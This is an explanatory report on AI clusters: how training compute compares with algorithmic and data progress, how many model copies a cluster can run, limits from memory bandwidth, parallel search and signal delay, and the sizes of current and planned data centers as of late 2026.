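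The frontier result depends on a doubtful compute figure for GPT-4.5. The team took its figures for large proprietary models from estimates by the website LifeArchitect.ai, and used 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5. With chips running at 30 percent of their 16-bit peak and costing $2 an hour, such a run would cost about $7.5 billion. But OpenAI spent about $500 million on all the final training runs behind the models it released around that time, including GPT-4.5, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). If the true figure for GPT-4.5 is fifteen times lower, compute contributes about 2.0 to the change instead of 2.9, which is still most of it. Compute also remained the largest factor when the team left out all the models with LifeArchitect.ai figures.

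The study excludes reasoning models because its data do not cover the compute these models use while answering. When the team added ten of them to the analysis, frontier progress depended less on scale.

The result also concerns progress over a period in which the best models' compute grew about 5,000-fold, and leading developers today are much closer together than that. By the same formula, OpenAI's 2.8-fold advantage over SpaceXAI would add 0.36 in log-odds. Models vary more than this even within one company. Those at the 90th percentile for compute efficiency did as well as those at the 10th would have with 41 times as much compute, a difference of 1.3 in log-odds. So a developer needs a great deal of compute to compete at the frontier, but among those that have it, differences in how well individual models use their compute can easily decide who is ahead.

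The study estimates that Microsoft's lasting advantage let it use compute 60 times as efficiently as small developers. Microsoft is known for its small Phi models, which it trained largely on text written by other models. For the five developers in the first table, the coefficients imply factors of about 5 (Meta) to 13 (xAI). The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are so imprecise that these developers may have no lasting advantage.

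### How fast methods improve

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same result. If reaching a score takes 10²⁵ FLOP one year and a quarter of that the next, progress was fourfold. Most estimates also count gains from better data.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of yearly progress in pre-training. The central estimates run from 3-fold to 20-fold, and the uncertainty ranges extend from about 1.5-fold to several hundredfold. The shared progress that Mertens and colleagues found, 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, is a little over threefold a year. Epoch's essay gives a guess of 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

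One way to measure progress is to find models with about the same ability and see how quickly the compute used to build them falls. But few models have both a known compute figure and a comparable score, so an estimate can depend on a single pair and give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute. At that rate, compute needs would fall 240-million-fold in a year. The other way is to fit a statistical model to many releases. This usually assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is false. One critique found that correcting for this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

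Even the slower estimated rates of progress are fast compared with the gaps between leading developers. OpenAI's 46 percent advantage over Anthropic is worth about four months of progress at 3-fold a year, and two months at 10-fold a year. A developer whose methods are a few months ahead could therefore match a rival with a considerably larger cluster.

But these rates are hard to reconcile with how little model designs have changed. DeepSeek-V3 came out about six years after GPT-2, so progress of 10-fold a year would mean a millionfold gain in efficiency between two models of broadly similar design. Better data is one possible explanation. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that it accounts for most of the gain, although changes to the models themselves may have begun to contribute more.

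The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment to separate the effects of better data and better model recipes. Patel and Han took a published model recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of them. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest text to the newest cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while changing the recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, and together they improved compute efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, well below the usual estimates.

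The largest of these runs used about a fifty-millionth of Grok 4's compute, and the balance may differ at the frontier. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. The paper also points out that much of the work on model design made larger runs possible, for example by keeping training stable, and the experiment does not measure that benefit.

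### Gains that need a large cluster

The other explanation is that some inventions save more compute the more of it a developer uses. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model and removed one improvement at a time. Most of the improvements had each cut the compute needed by less than half, and their combined gain was well below the product of their separate gains.

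The team then compared two designs at several sizes. The older design, the LSTM, reads a text one token at a time. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, can process all the tokens of a training text in parallel. Most large language models now use it. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

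This happens when the two designs have different exponents in their scaling laws. Suppose the avoidable loss is aC^(−p) with the old method and bC^(−q) with the new one. If the new method needs only C/f to match what the old one does with C, setting the two losses equal gives

f = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

If p equals q, the new method saves the same factor f at every scale. If q is larger than p, f grows with the compute budget C. For example, if p is 80 percent of q, f grows as C^0.2, so a developer with a hundred times the compute saves a factor 2.5 times as large.

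Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they estimate that moving from the LSTM to the early transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Switching from Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size to Hoffmann and colleagues' cut it by another factor of 3.7, because the older advice wasted little compute in small runs but much more in large ones. All the other improvements they counted contributed a factor of 2.6. Together, these gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same period may have been only 20-fold.

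If this is right, developers with large clusters have gained far more from better methods than developers with small ones. They are also better placed to discover these methods, since an idea that helps at scale may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case, in which better algorithms stop improving an AI once they have advanced too far ahead of the compute available to train it.

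However, this evidence relies on a very long extrapolation. The largest model tested had 29 million parameters, and the runs used about 100,000 times less compute than the budgets the conclusions cover. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune transformers at scale, while few ever tried with LSTMs, so the comparison may understate how well LSTMs can perform. Epoch AI adds that models recently improved over a year in which training compute hardly grew, which better data explains more easily.

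The appendix to the study by Mertens and colleagues offers some independent support. It reports separate regressions for major developers' smaller and larger models, with 61 models in each group. Shared progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by about 1.7 for the smaller models and about 50 for the larger ones. The margins of error are wide, and the estimate for the smaller models is consistent with no shared progress, but the difference is in the direction Gundlach and colleagues would expect.

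Methods of this kind mainly help the leading group pull away from everyone else, and do little to separate developers of similar size. If savings grow as C^0.2, OpenAI's 46 percent compute advantage over Anthropic would give it an extra saving of only 8 percent.

### The case for small developers

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that small developers will nevertheless catch up. Their "meek" developer spends $1,000 on each training run, year after year. The leader starts with the same budget but multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. Both profit equally from chips that do 1.4 times as much per dollar each year and from methods that become 2.8 times as efficient. The loss follows a scaling law like that of Hoffmann and colleagues:

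L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

The meek developer's effective compute (its FLOP multiplied by the gain from better methods) grows 3.92-fold a year, and the leader's grows 14-fold. With an initial budget of 10²⁰ FLOP, the gap between their losses after t years is

gap = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The gap widens at first because the leader's loss falls faster. It then narrows because the leader has little avoidable loss left to remove, while the meek developer still has plenty. The gap peaks at 0.20 after 3.3 years and falls to 0.09 after ten, even though the leader by then spends about 340,000 times as much. After twenty years the gap is 0.01, and the leader would be spending more than $100 trillion on a training run.

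The argument assumes that both developers are learning to predict the same fixed body of text, so their prediction error has the same floor, which the leader approaches first. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson say they are uncertain whether their model holds when an AI learns by reinforcement learning or from data it generates itself, since it can then learn skills that are not in human text. A leader could also use its compute for new kinds of training, where it would again have plenty to gain.

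The model also assumes that both developers benefit equally from better methods. Hans Gundlach and Neil Thompson, who co-wrote both papers, later found evidence against this in their work on LSTMs and transformers. A 20-fold gain in eleven years is about 1.3-fold a year. If the meek developer's methods improve at only that rate and everything else in the model stays the same, the gap peaks at 0.43 after 4.7 years and is still 0.32 after ten. The gap eventually closes, but the leader keeps a substantial advantage for much longer.

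Even a small gap in loss can matter, as it did between Gopher and Chinchilla. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson calculate how many tokens of text an ideal observer, who knows the probability each model gives to every token, would need to tell with 95 percent confidence which model predicts better. The number is about 2.65 divided by the gap, so a gap of 0.09 requires about 30 tokens and a gap of 0.01 only a few hundred. They also accept that a slightly better model might win most contests between AIs, much as a slightly faster runner wins most races.

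The paper's own data on real models are mixed. Models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use came close to the best models on MMLU-Pro. But when models were compared by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to be constant or growing. The price comparison is also more relevant to users than to developers, because a person with little money can rent an excellent model cheaply when somebody else has paid to train it.

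Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can make a small developer look more independent than it is. According to Epoch AI, an early example called DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. Such comparisons usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation can therefore bring a follower close to the leader with little compute of its own, but only if it can train on the leader's outputs.

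### Experiments and final runs

Developers use most of their R&D compute to test ideas at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release, rather than for the final training run that produces a finished model. Denain and Wu compared OpenAI's spending with that of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose theirs when they went public. They estimated the cost of each final run from its FLOP, the chips' efficiency and their rental price.

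| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6 percent | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax (October 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6 percent | $32 million | $109 million |
| Z.ai (July 2024 to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3 percent | $27 million | $189 million |

Final runs' shares would be somewhat higher in FLOP than in dollars, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail or researchers are fixing bugs. Still, comparing final runs alone understates the gap in spending between these companies. OpenAI outspent MiniMax 15-fold on final runs and about 41-fold on everything else, and it outspent Z.ai 18-fold and 24-fold, respectively.

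This makes it hard to treat compute and technique as competing explanations for who leads. When Mertens and colleagues credit a company's gains to its secret sauce, part of those gains may come from earlier experiments. Those experiments also took compute, but the formula counts only the compute that went into the model itself. And if some methods can only be shown to work at large scale, many small experiments cannot replace a few big ones. Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale.

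A company behind the frontier can avoid some of this exploratory work by reading published research, hiring people who know what worked, or training on a leading model's answers. MiniMax's relatively high share of R&D compute for final runs fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused the company of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. But leaving out MiniMax's video models lowers that share to about 12 percent, which shrinks the difference. Z.ai was also behind the frontier, yet it used nearly as large a share of its R&D compute for experiments and other exploratory work as OpenAI did.

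## What does a larger cluster buy once the model is trained?

Once a training run ends, its chips can run the finished model. The developer can use them to run more copies, make each copy faster, or have the model search longer and more widely for the answer to one hard problem. A larger cluster allows many more copies but makes each one only slightly faster. How much it helps with search depends on the problem.

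### Counting copies

A copy is one running instance of the model, working on its own task. To write a token, it performs about 2 FLOP for each active parameter. (Many large models use only some of their weights for any given token, and the active parameters are the ones in use.) The number of copies a cluster can run at once is therefore

copies = (chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilization) / (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per copy)

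Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice.

With 16-bit numbers, each H100e performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A cluster of 1.5 million H100e, the higher of the two estimates for Colossus 2, therefore delivers 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 10 percent utilization. A model with 200 billion active parameters needs 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so the cluster can generate 375 million tokens per second, enough for 7.5 million copies at 50 tokens per second each. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

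| Assumption | Low-count value | High-count value |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 5 percent: 3.75 million copies | 30 percent: 22.5 million |
| Active parameters | 300 billion: 5 million | 50 billion: 30 million |
| Number format | 16-bit: 7.5 million | 8-bit: 15 million |
| Tokens per second per copy | 500: 0.75 million | 10: 37.5 million |

The ranges for utilization and active parameters come from Epoch AI's estimate of how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy with GPT-5. The example cluster runs 2.5 million copies if both values are at the unfavorable end of their ranges, and 180 million if both are at the favorable end and the chips use 8-bit numbers.

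The number of copies also rises as models of a given ability get cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, a developer could run about 13 times as many copies of a model with last year's ability for the same money. Most developers would rather use part of that gain for a better model.

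### From copies to workers

A copy can do more or less than one person's work, depending on how many tokens it needs for a task. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day in the autumn of 2025, when OpenAI had about 480,000 H100e for inference. People think at about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If a token from GPT-5 were worth as much as a token of human thought, OpenAI would have had the equivalent of 80 million workers.

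A token from the model is probably worth less than a token of human thought. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. At that rate, the cluster could do the work of between 2.4 million and 24 million people, fewer than if the tokens were worth the same. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and estimated 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides the hardware's speed by a guess at the speed of a human brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, gives only about 100,000.

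Each copy in the example writes 4.3 million tokens a day when it runs without breaks. By the METR figures, that is the daily work of between half a software engineer and five. This holds only for tasks the model can do, and if one copy can't do a task, a million copies often can't either. Running more copies of the six models that fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee in November 2026 would not have enabled them to meet it on the same assignments.

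### Why memory usually runs out first

Utilization is only 10 percent mainly because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. To write a token for a copy of the model, they have to read the model's weights and that copy's context, which is stored data about the text it has read and written so far. They can read the weights once for a whole batch of copies, but they have to read each copy's context separately.

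*Batch Size Math*, a summary of a lecture by Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, sets out the two limits. In slightly adapted form, a step in which every copy in the batch writes one token takes at least as long as the larger of these:

time for arithmetic = 2AB/F

time for memory = (M + BK)/W

- A is the number of active parameters and B the number of copies in the batch.
- F is the chips' combined speed in FLOP/s.
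- M is the size of the weights in bytes, and K the size of one copy's context.
- W is the memory bandwidth, the number of bytes that the chips can read per second.

Suppose 72 H100s work together, each reading 3.35 terabytes (TB) per second. At 50 tokens per second for each copy, a step lasts 20 milliseconds. In that time the chips could do the arithmetic for 3,600 copies and read 4.8 TB, of which the weights take up 0.4 TB at two bytes per parameter. If each copy has a context of 100,000 tokens, at 100 kilobytes per token, K is 10 gigabytes and the chips have time to read about 440 contexts. Memory therefore limits the group to about 440 copies, and utilization to 12 percent. With contexts of a million tokens, the group could run only 44 copies, and utilization would be about 1 percent.

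Agents that work for hours build up long contexts, so the shortage is worst for the kind of work that would make copies most valuable. Models that use only a fraction of their weights for each token worsen the shortage, because different copies need different weights and the chips end up reading nearly all of them.

High-bandwidth memory also limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) starts from projected shipments of this memory for 2025 through 2027. It finds that the compute produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. These agents could work more hours than all American knowledge workers combined, if builders get the chips into working data centers on time and customers find enough work for the agents.

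### Faster copies

Adding chips does little to speed up a single copy of a model. Spreading the copy over more chips lets them read its weights faster, but they have to exchange results many times for every token, and these exchanges eventually take up most of the time. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* finds that the time per token grows with the square root of the model's size and shrinks with the cube root of memory bandwidth. A model four times larger therefore runs half as fast, and eight times the bandwidth only doubles a copy's speed. Once a copy has the group of chips that runs it fastest, additional racks can only serve additional copies.

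A developer can also run fewer copies at higher speed by using smaller batches. AI companies sell fast modes that generate text about 2.5 times as quickly for six times the price per token. If the price reflects hardware costs, the same chips generate a sixth as many tokens in fast mode. Because each copy generates tokens 2.5 times as fast, the chips can run only a fifteenth as many copies, which in the example cluster means 500,000 instead of 7.5 million.

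At 50 tokens per second, a copy of the model produces text about six times as fast as a person thinks, by Epoch AI's conversion. A line of reasoning a million tokens long would take it five and a half hours, or a little over two in fast mode. Even the owner of a cluster covering a continent would wait about as long as anyone else with the same chips.

### Searching longer and wider

As the last example suggests, a reasoning model that thinks longer needs a few chips for a long time. A large cluster helps when many copies of the model can also work on the same problem at once.

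If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently had a 10 percent chance of success, 50 attempts would solve the problem 99.5 percent of the time. Measured gains are much smaller. On the planning puzzles that Cheng and colleagues gave the Qwen model, 1,024 attempts were only five to nine times as likely to produce a solution as a single attempt. If the attempts had been independent, they would have solved practically every puzzle.

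The formula fails because the model is more likely to solve some puzzles than others. If it solves half of them 20 percent of the time and the other half never, it will solve an average of 10 percent with one attempt at each. Ten attempts raise that to 45 percent and twenty to 49, but no number of attempts can raise it above 50. Real puzzles vary more smoothly in difficulty, so the success rate levels off more gradually, but more attempts still help only on puzzles the model has some chance of solving.

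A person or program also has to pick out the right answer. A proof checker or a set of software tests does this with little computing power, which makes mathematics and programming good subjects for wide search. Without a checker, the developer can take the copies' most common answer, but adding more copies soon stops changing that answer, even if it is wrong.

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel imagines a company that spends $100 billion a year on inference for one AI chief executive, which would simulate how regulators and rivals might respond to a thousand alternative strategies. Each decision might be valuable enough to justify the cost. But the same model would produce all the simulations, so an error in predicting the regulator's response could easily recur in every one.

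In OpenAI's figures on the use of agents inside a company, as reported by the investor Tunguz, a 40-fold increase in compute spending bought three times as many hours of work. If that relationship held generally, each tenfold increase in spending would double the hours of work. Some of the money may have bought harder or better work, which a count of hours would not show. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours also needed human intervention, and a larger cluster does not increase the number of people available to intervene.

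### Copies and independent experts

The planning puzzles show copies failing together. The same thing happens when copies make estimates or judgments, and statistics gives a measure of the loss. Suppose n advisers each make an error of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two advisers' errors is ρ. Averaging their answers is then as good as averaging those of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

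independent advisers. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred advisers are worth about nine independent ones, and a million are worth ten. The limit is 1/ρ however many the cluster can run.

Copies of one model have the same weights and learned from the same text, so their errors probably correlate strongly. Switching to another company's model reduces the correlation less than one might expect. Patel writes in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that there are fewer than five prominent AI minds, and that they are quite similar because they trained on roughly the same data. Human experts also share textbooks and fashions, so their errors correlate too, though less strongly. A developer can reduce the correlation between copies by giving them different information, instructions or extra training.

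This matters little when the copies have different jobs. Ten thousand copies translating ten thousand documents do ten thousand times the work of one, even if they all mistranslate the same idiom. Answering customers, checking separate files for bugs and testing candidate drugs in simulation are just as easy to divide. A long proof is hard to divide if each step depends on the one before, and so is the design of a machine whose parts all have to fit together.

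Amdahl's law, a standard result in parallel computing, describes the limit. If a share s of a project has to happen in sequence and n copies can split up the rest, they finish it faster than a single copy by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If 1 percent of a task has to be done in sequence, a thousand copies of the model finish it about 91 times as fast as one copy, and a million finish it about 100 times as fast. The additional 999,000 copies cut the time by only about 9 percent, so they would be much more useful on other projects.

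### The "country of geniuses"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls a cluster full of copies of a model a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that the model would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could do anything a person can do remotely with a computer, and would carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. The chips used to train it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, either on separate tasks or together. Amodei asks readers to imagine being a national security adviser when 50 million such geniuses suddenly appear somewhere in the world, able to take ten cognitive actions for every one a human takes.

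He expected clusters to be large enough for this by about 2027, and the arithmetic roughly supports that. Ten times human thinking speed is about 83 tokens per second, at which the example cluster could run 4.5 million copies. At a hundred times human speed, it could run 450,000 copies if utilization stayed at 10 percent, but utilization would fall, so the number would be lower. A cluster of this size could therefore provide the millions of copies or the hundredfold speed, but probably not both. We also can't infer from the chip count whether the copies would be geniuses. A model that good might need more active parameters or far more thinking per task, and either would reduce the number of copies.

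Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* questions the common assumption that a company will train a digital researcher on a large cluster and then run millions of instances on the same cluster. To do so, the company would have to give up training its next model there or turn away paying customers. OpenAI's even split between inference and R&D in 2025 suggests that halving the estimated number of instances is a reasonable first correction.

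Amodei himself raised another limit in his earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", by analogy with an air force that has run out of planes and gains little from more pilots. In biology, the scarce inputs include good data and time for experiments, since cells take days to grow and human trials take years. He still thought the returns were high. He estimated that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in the field, and that many of these discoveries don't depend on one another. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, for some 25 years before anyone saw that it could edit genes.

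Amodei forecast 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He was very skeptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, because some discoveries have to wait for others and experiments take time to repeat. So even he expected millions of geniuses to speed biology up only about tenfold, the limit Amdahl's law gives when a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence. That would still be an enormous change, though the forecast rests on his experience as a biologist and a few historical cases.

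Most jobs also require knowledge the copies don't have, and running more copies doesn't help if none of them can learn it. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argues that a human assistant would learn it from a little feedback on how that lab prepares its slides, and that nobody will build a training program for each of the hundred small judgments in a working day.

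### Pooling what the copies learn

If copies could learn on the job, running more of them would also provide more experience to learn from. Patel argued to Sutskever on this basis that a model whose copies merged their lessons could become superintelligent without any redesign. A million copies would collect about 2,700 years of experience in a day. If each handled one case a day, together they would see a problem that occurs once in 10,000 cases about a hundred times a day, while a person could go a whole career without seeing it.

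Patel credits Beren Millidge with a sketch of how the pooling might work. Specialized agents would do jobs and bring what they learned back to a central "hive mind" model, which would absorb it in batches through distillation. In his essay on automated firms, Patel adds that copies might pass on written summaries, share internal representations directly or make targeted edits to the weights. He gives the essay's overall picture a 25 percent chance of being roughly right.

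Current models mostly cannot learn this way. Their weights stay fixed after release, so an agent that needs to remember something for the next session writes a note. Patel compares this to a line of students who have never touched a saxophone. Each takes one lesson and leaves written advice for the next, but however good the notes are, the last student won't play well on the first try. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* calls the inability to keep learning one of the biggest obstacles to truly general models.

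If every copy had its own weights, the cluster could run far fewer of them. The model in the example takes up 400 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of five H100s. The cluster could therefore hold at most 300,000 copies instead of running 7.5 million, and each would write only about 40 tokens per second. Patel estimates that serving one user's private version of a large model could take over a hundred times as much compute as serving a shared one. Small add-on sets of weights avoid most of the extra memory and compute, if they can hold everything a copy needs to learn.

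Patel concedes that merging the lessons is harder still. Two copies doing different jobs may adjust the same weights in opposite directions, and averaging those weights could make the merged model worse at both jobs. He expects developers to solve this problem eventually. A merged model would also inherit bad lessons, including any that a malicious user had planted.

Patel has given the strongest reasons to doubt a sudden takeoff from pooling. He thinks human-level learning on the job may take another 5 to 10 years and will arrive in stages, giving rivals time to copy each one. He also expects diminishing returns: the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal from their clients, the next thousand less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. How quickly returns fall depends on how much of a job consists of rare cases, which probably differs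 a lot between jobs such as tax advice and surgery.

Even if copies of the model could perfectly pool what they learn, the merged model would mainly gain breadth. It would know every job as well as a good practitioner does, which no person comes close to doing, and it would be superhuman at problems that need several kinds of expertise at once. Whether it would also surpass the best surgeon at surgery depends on how well it learns from experience, and adding copies would not change how well it learns.

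### One mind or many?

Patel writes that a firm made of copies would look from outside like a unified intelligence. Signals across a large cluster take time, though, and Anders Sandberg worked out what that implies for very large minds in a paper on "Jupiter brains", hypothetical computers the size of a planet or larger. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, compares the time a signal needs to cross a system with the time the system takes for one basic step:

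S = length / (signal speed × time per step)

When S is far below 1, every part can receive information from every other part before the next step, but when S is far above 1, each part has to take many steps without new information from the rest.

A coast-to-coast cluster in North America would be about 4,500 km wide. Light travels through optical fiber at roughly 200,000 km per second, so a signal would take about 22.5 milliseconds to cross the cluster, slightly longer than the 20 milliseconds a copy takes to write one token at 50 tokens per second. The table compares this cluster with Sandberg's examples, assuming a model with 100 layers (the successive stages of calculation behind each token).

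| System | Step | S |
|---|---|---|
| Microprocessor in 1999 | one clock cycle | 0.001–0.01 |
| Human brain | one firing cycle of a neuron | about 1 |
| Internet in 1999 | not specified | about 3 |
| Continent-wide cluster | one token | about 1.1 |
| Continent-wide cluster | one layer of the model | about 110 |

The last row shows why one copy should stay in one place. If each layer had to send its results across the continent, a single token would take more than two seconds. (Training has a different version of this problem, because the sites have to combine their updates.) Distance would barely slow down copies that send each other messages, because writing a 1,000-token message takes 20 seconds and sending it across the continent adds about 0.1% to that.

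Sandberg calculated that a human-like mind running at normal speed could extend over 30,000 km, far more than the width of a continent, before delays started to slow it down. The limit shrinks as the mind speeds up, to 3,000 km at ten times human speed and 300 km at a hundred times. The faster members of Amodei's country could therefore form a tightly unified mind only if they all ran in the same region.

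Larger minds remain possible if they work in layers. Sandberg points out that people react quickly even though the brain as a whole is slow, because low-level systems handle most perception and movement and the slower, higher levels intervene when needed. He conjectures that a bigger mind could have more such levels, with the highest ones running very slowly. According to his later post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a planet-sized system can keep all its parts in step at no more than about 25 cycles per second. To run faster, it has to split into subsystems that stay in step internally and communicate with one another more slowly.

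A cluster of language models is limited more by how much each copy can read than by the speed of light. The 7.5 million copies in the example together write 375 million tokens per second, which would fill a context of a million tokens in under 3 milliseconds. Some copies would therefore have to summarize the work of others, and more copies would have to summarize those summaries, much as managers do in a large company. The copy at the top would know only what the summaries had kept. Exchanging internal representations directly might lose less information than exchanging text, but each copy would still have to choose what to read.

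Copies with the same weights have the same skills, habits and blind spots, but they can be given different information and put on different sides of a dispute. For example, two law firms can rent the same model on the same cluster and have it write the opposing briefs in one lawsuit.

A shared memory would let the copies work from the same facts, to the extent that each could find the relevant ones in time. But a false entry could mislead millions of copies whose mistakes would otherwise be independent.

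Whether the copies act together depends mostly on whether they share goals. Patel expects a firm of copies to escape the usual conflict between what employees want and what the company wants. That assumes the copies have the same goals in every situation, and Amodei warns that models are known to behave differently under different circumstances. Learning on the job could make the copies differ more, because one that has spent a year in sales and one that has spent it in safety testing would have different experiences built into their weights. Frequent merging would reduce these differences, but it would also make the copies' errors more alike. Patel thinks that even a firm of perfectly loyal copies would need an outside test of its plans, such as profit and loss, because a company that grows too large can optimize for something its customers don't want.

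## How large are AI clusters now, and how large could they become?

As of December 2026, the largest known AI data center is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI estimates that its computing hardware can draw 1,246 MW, about 1.5 times the city of San Diego's average use, and that its chips total about 1.5 million H100e. It took the lead in power after November 6, when Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed New Carlisle first with 1,037 MW and Colossus 2 second with 946 MW.

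| Site | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

New Carlisle is second by power but third by computing capacity because Amazon fills it with its own Trainium chips, which do about a third less 8-bit arithmetic per watt than the mostly Nvidia chips at the other four sites. Epoch AI expects its estimate of a site's IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, so New Carlisle could have more power than the site ranked first.

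A large data center may not operate as one large cluster, because its owner can divide it among several customers or run many small jobs on it. The average site also draws only 60 to 80 percent of its capacity because of idle time and maintenance. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts (GW), of which Colossus 2 accounts for about 8 percent.

### How fast the record has grown

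In September 2024 the largest site was Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100e. Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to the ten successive records for the largest site between August 2024 and May 2026 and found that the record grew 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Extended to December 2026, the curve gives 1.5 million H100e, almost exactly what Colossus 2 now has.

The growth rate is uncertain because it is fitted to only ten data points, each of which is an estimate. When Epoch AI varied the data at random within their margins of error, most of the fitted growth rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, which corresponds to a doubling time of five to ten months.

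The record for power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months since mid-2024, or about 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. More efficient chips explain the difference. If computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year while power grows 2.3-fold, capacity per watt must grow about 1.4-fold. That matches Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which reports that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year.

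Over a longer period, growth was slower still. Human Progress quotes an earlier Epoch AI analysis in which the power needs of the leading systems doubled every year. At that rate, the largest system would need 9 GW in 2030. Doubling every ten months from Colossus 2's present size would give 23 GW by mid-2030.

Epoch AI expects growth in the largest cluster to pause until the second half of 2027, because it knows of no site that will be much larger than Colossus 2 before then. Two sites should then far surpass it: QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa, with 3.5 million H100 equivalents in November 2027, and Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million in January 2028. Epoch AI describes this as a return to the trend, although the fitted curve would reach about 5.3 million by then.

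### Sites under construction and sites on paper

Companies have announced far larger sites than any they have started to build. Construction has begun at the first five sites in the table, and their figures are Epoch AI's estimates of final IT power. The last two sites have only been announced. Their figures come from the companies and may include cooling and other overheads.

| Site | Status in late 2026 | Final size | Completion |
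|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | partly running | 2.3 GW | spring 2028 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | partly running | 1.9 GW | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico (Oracle) | under construction | 1.75 GW | 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | under construction | 1.6 GW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | partly running | 1.5 GW | 2027 |
| Ohio (SB Energy, for OpenAI) | lease agreed | 4.25 GW, possibly 8 GW | no firm date |
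| Colossus 3, Arizona (SpaceX) | awaiting local approval | up to 6 GW | no firm date |

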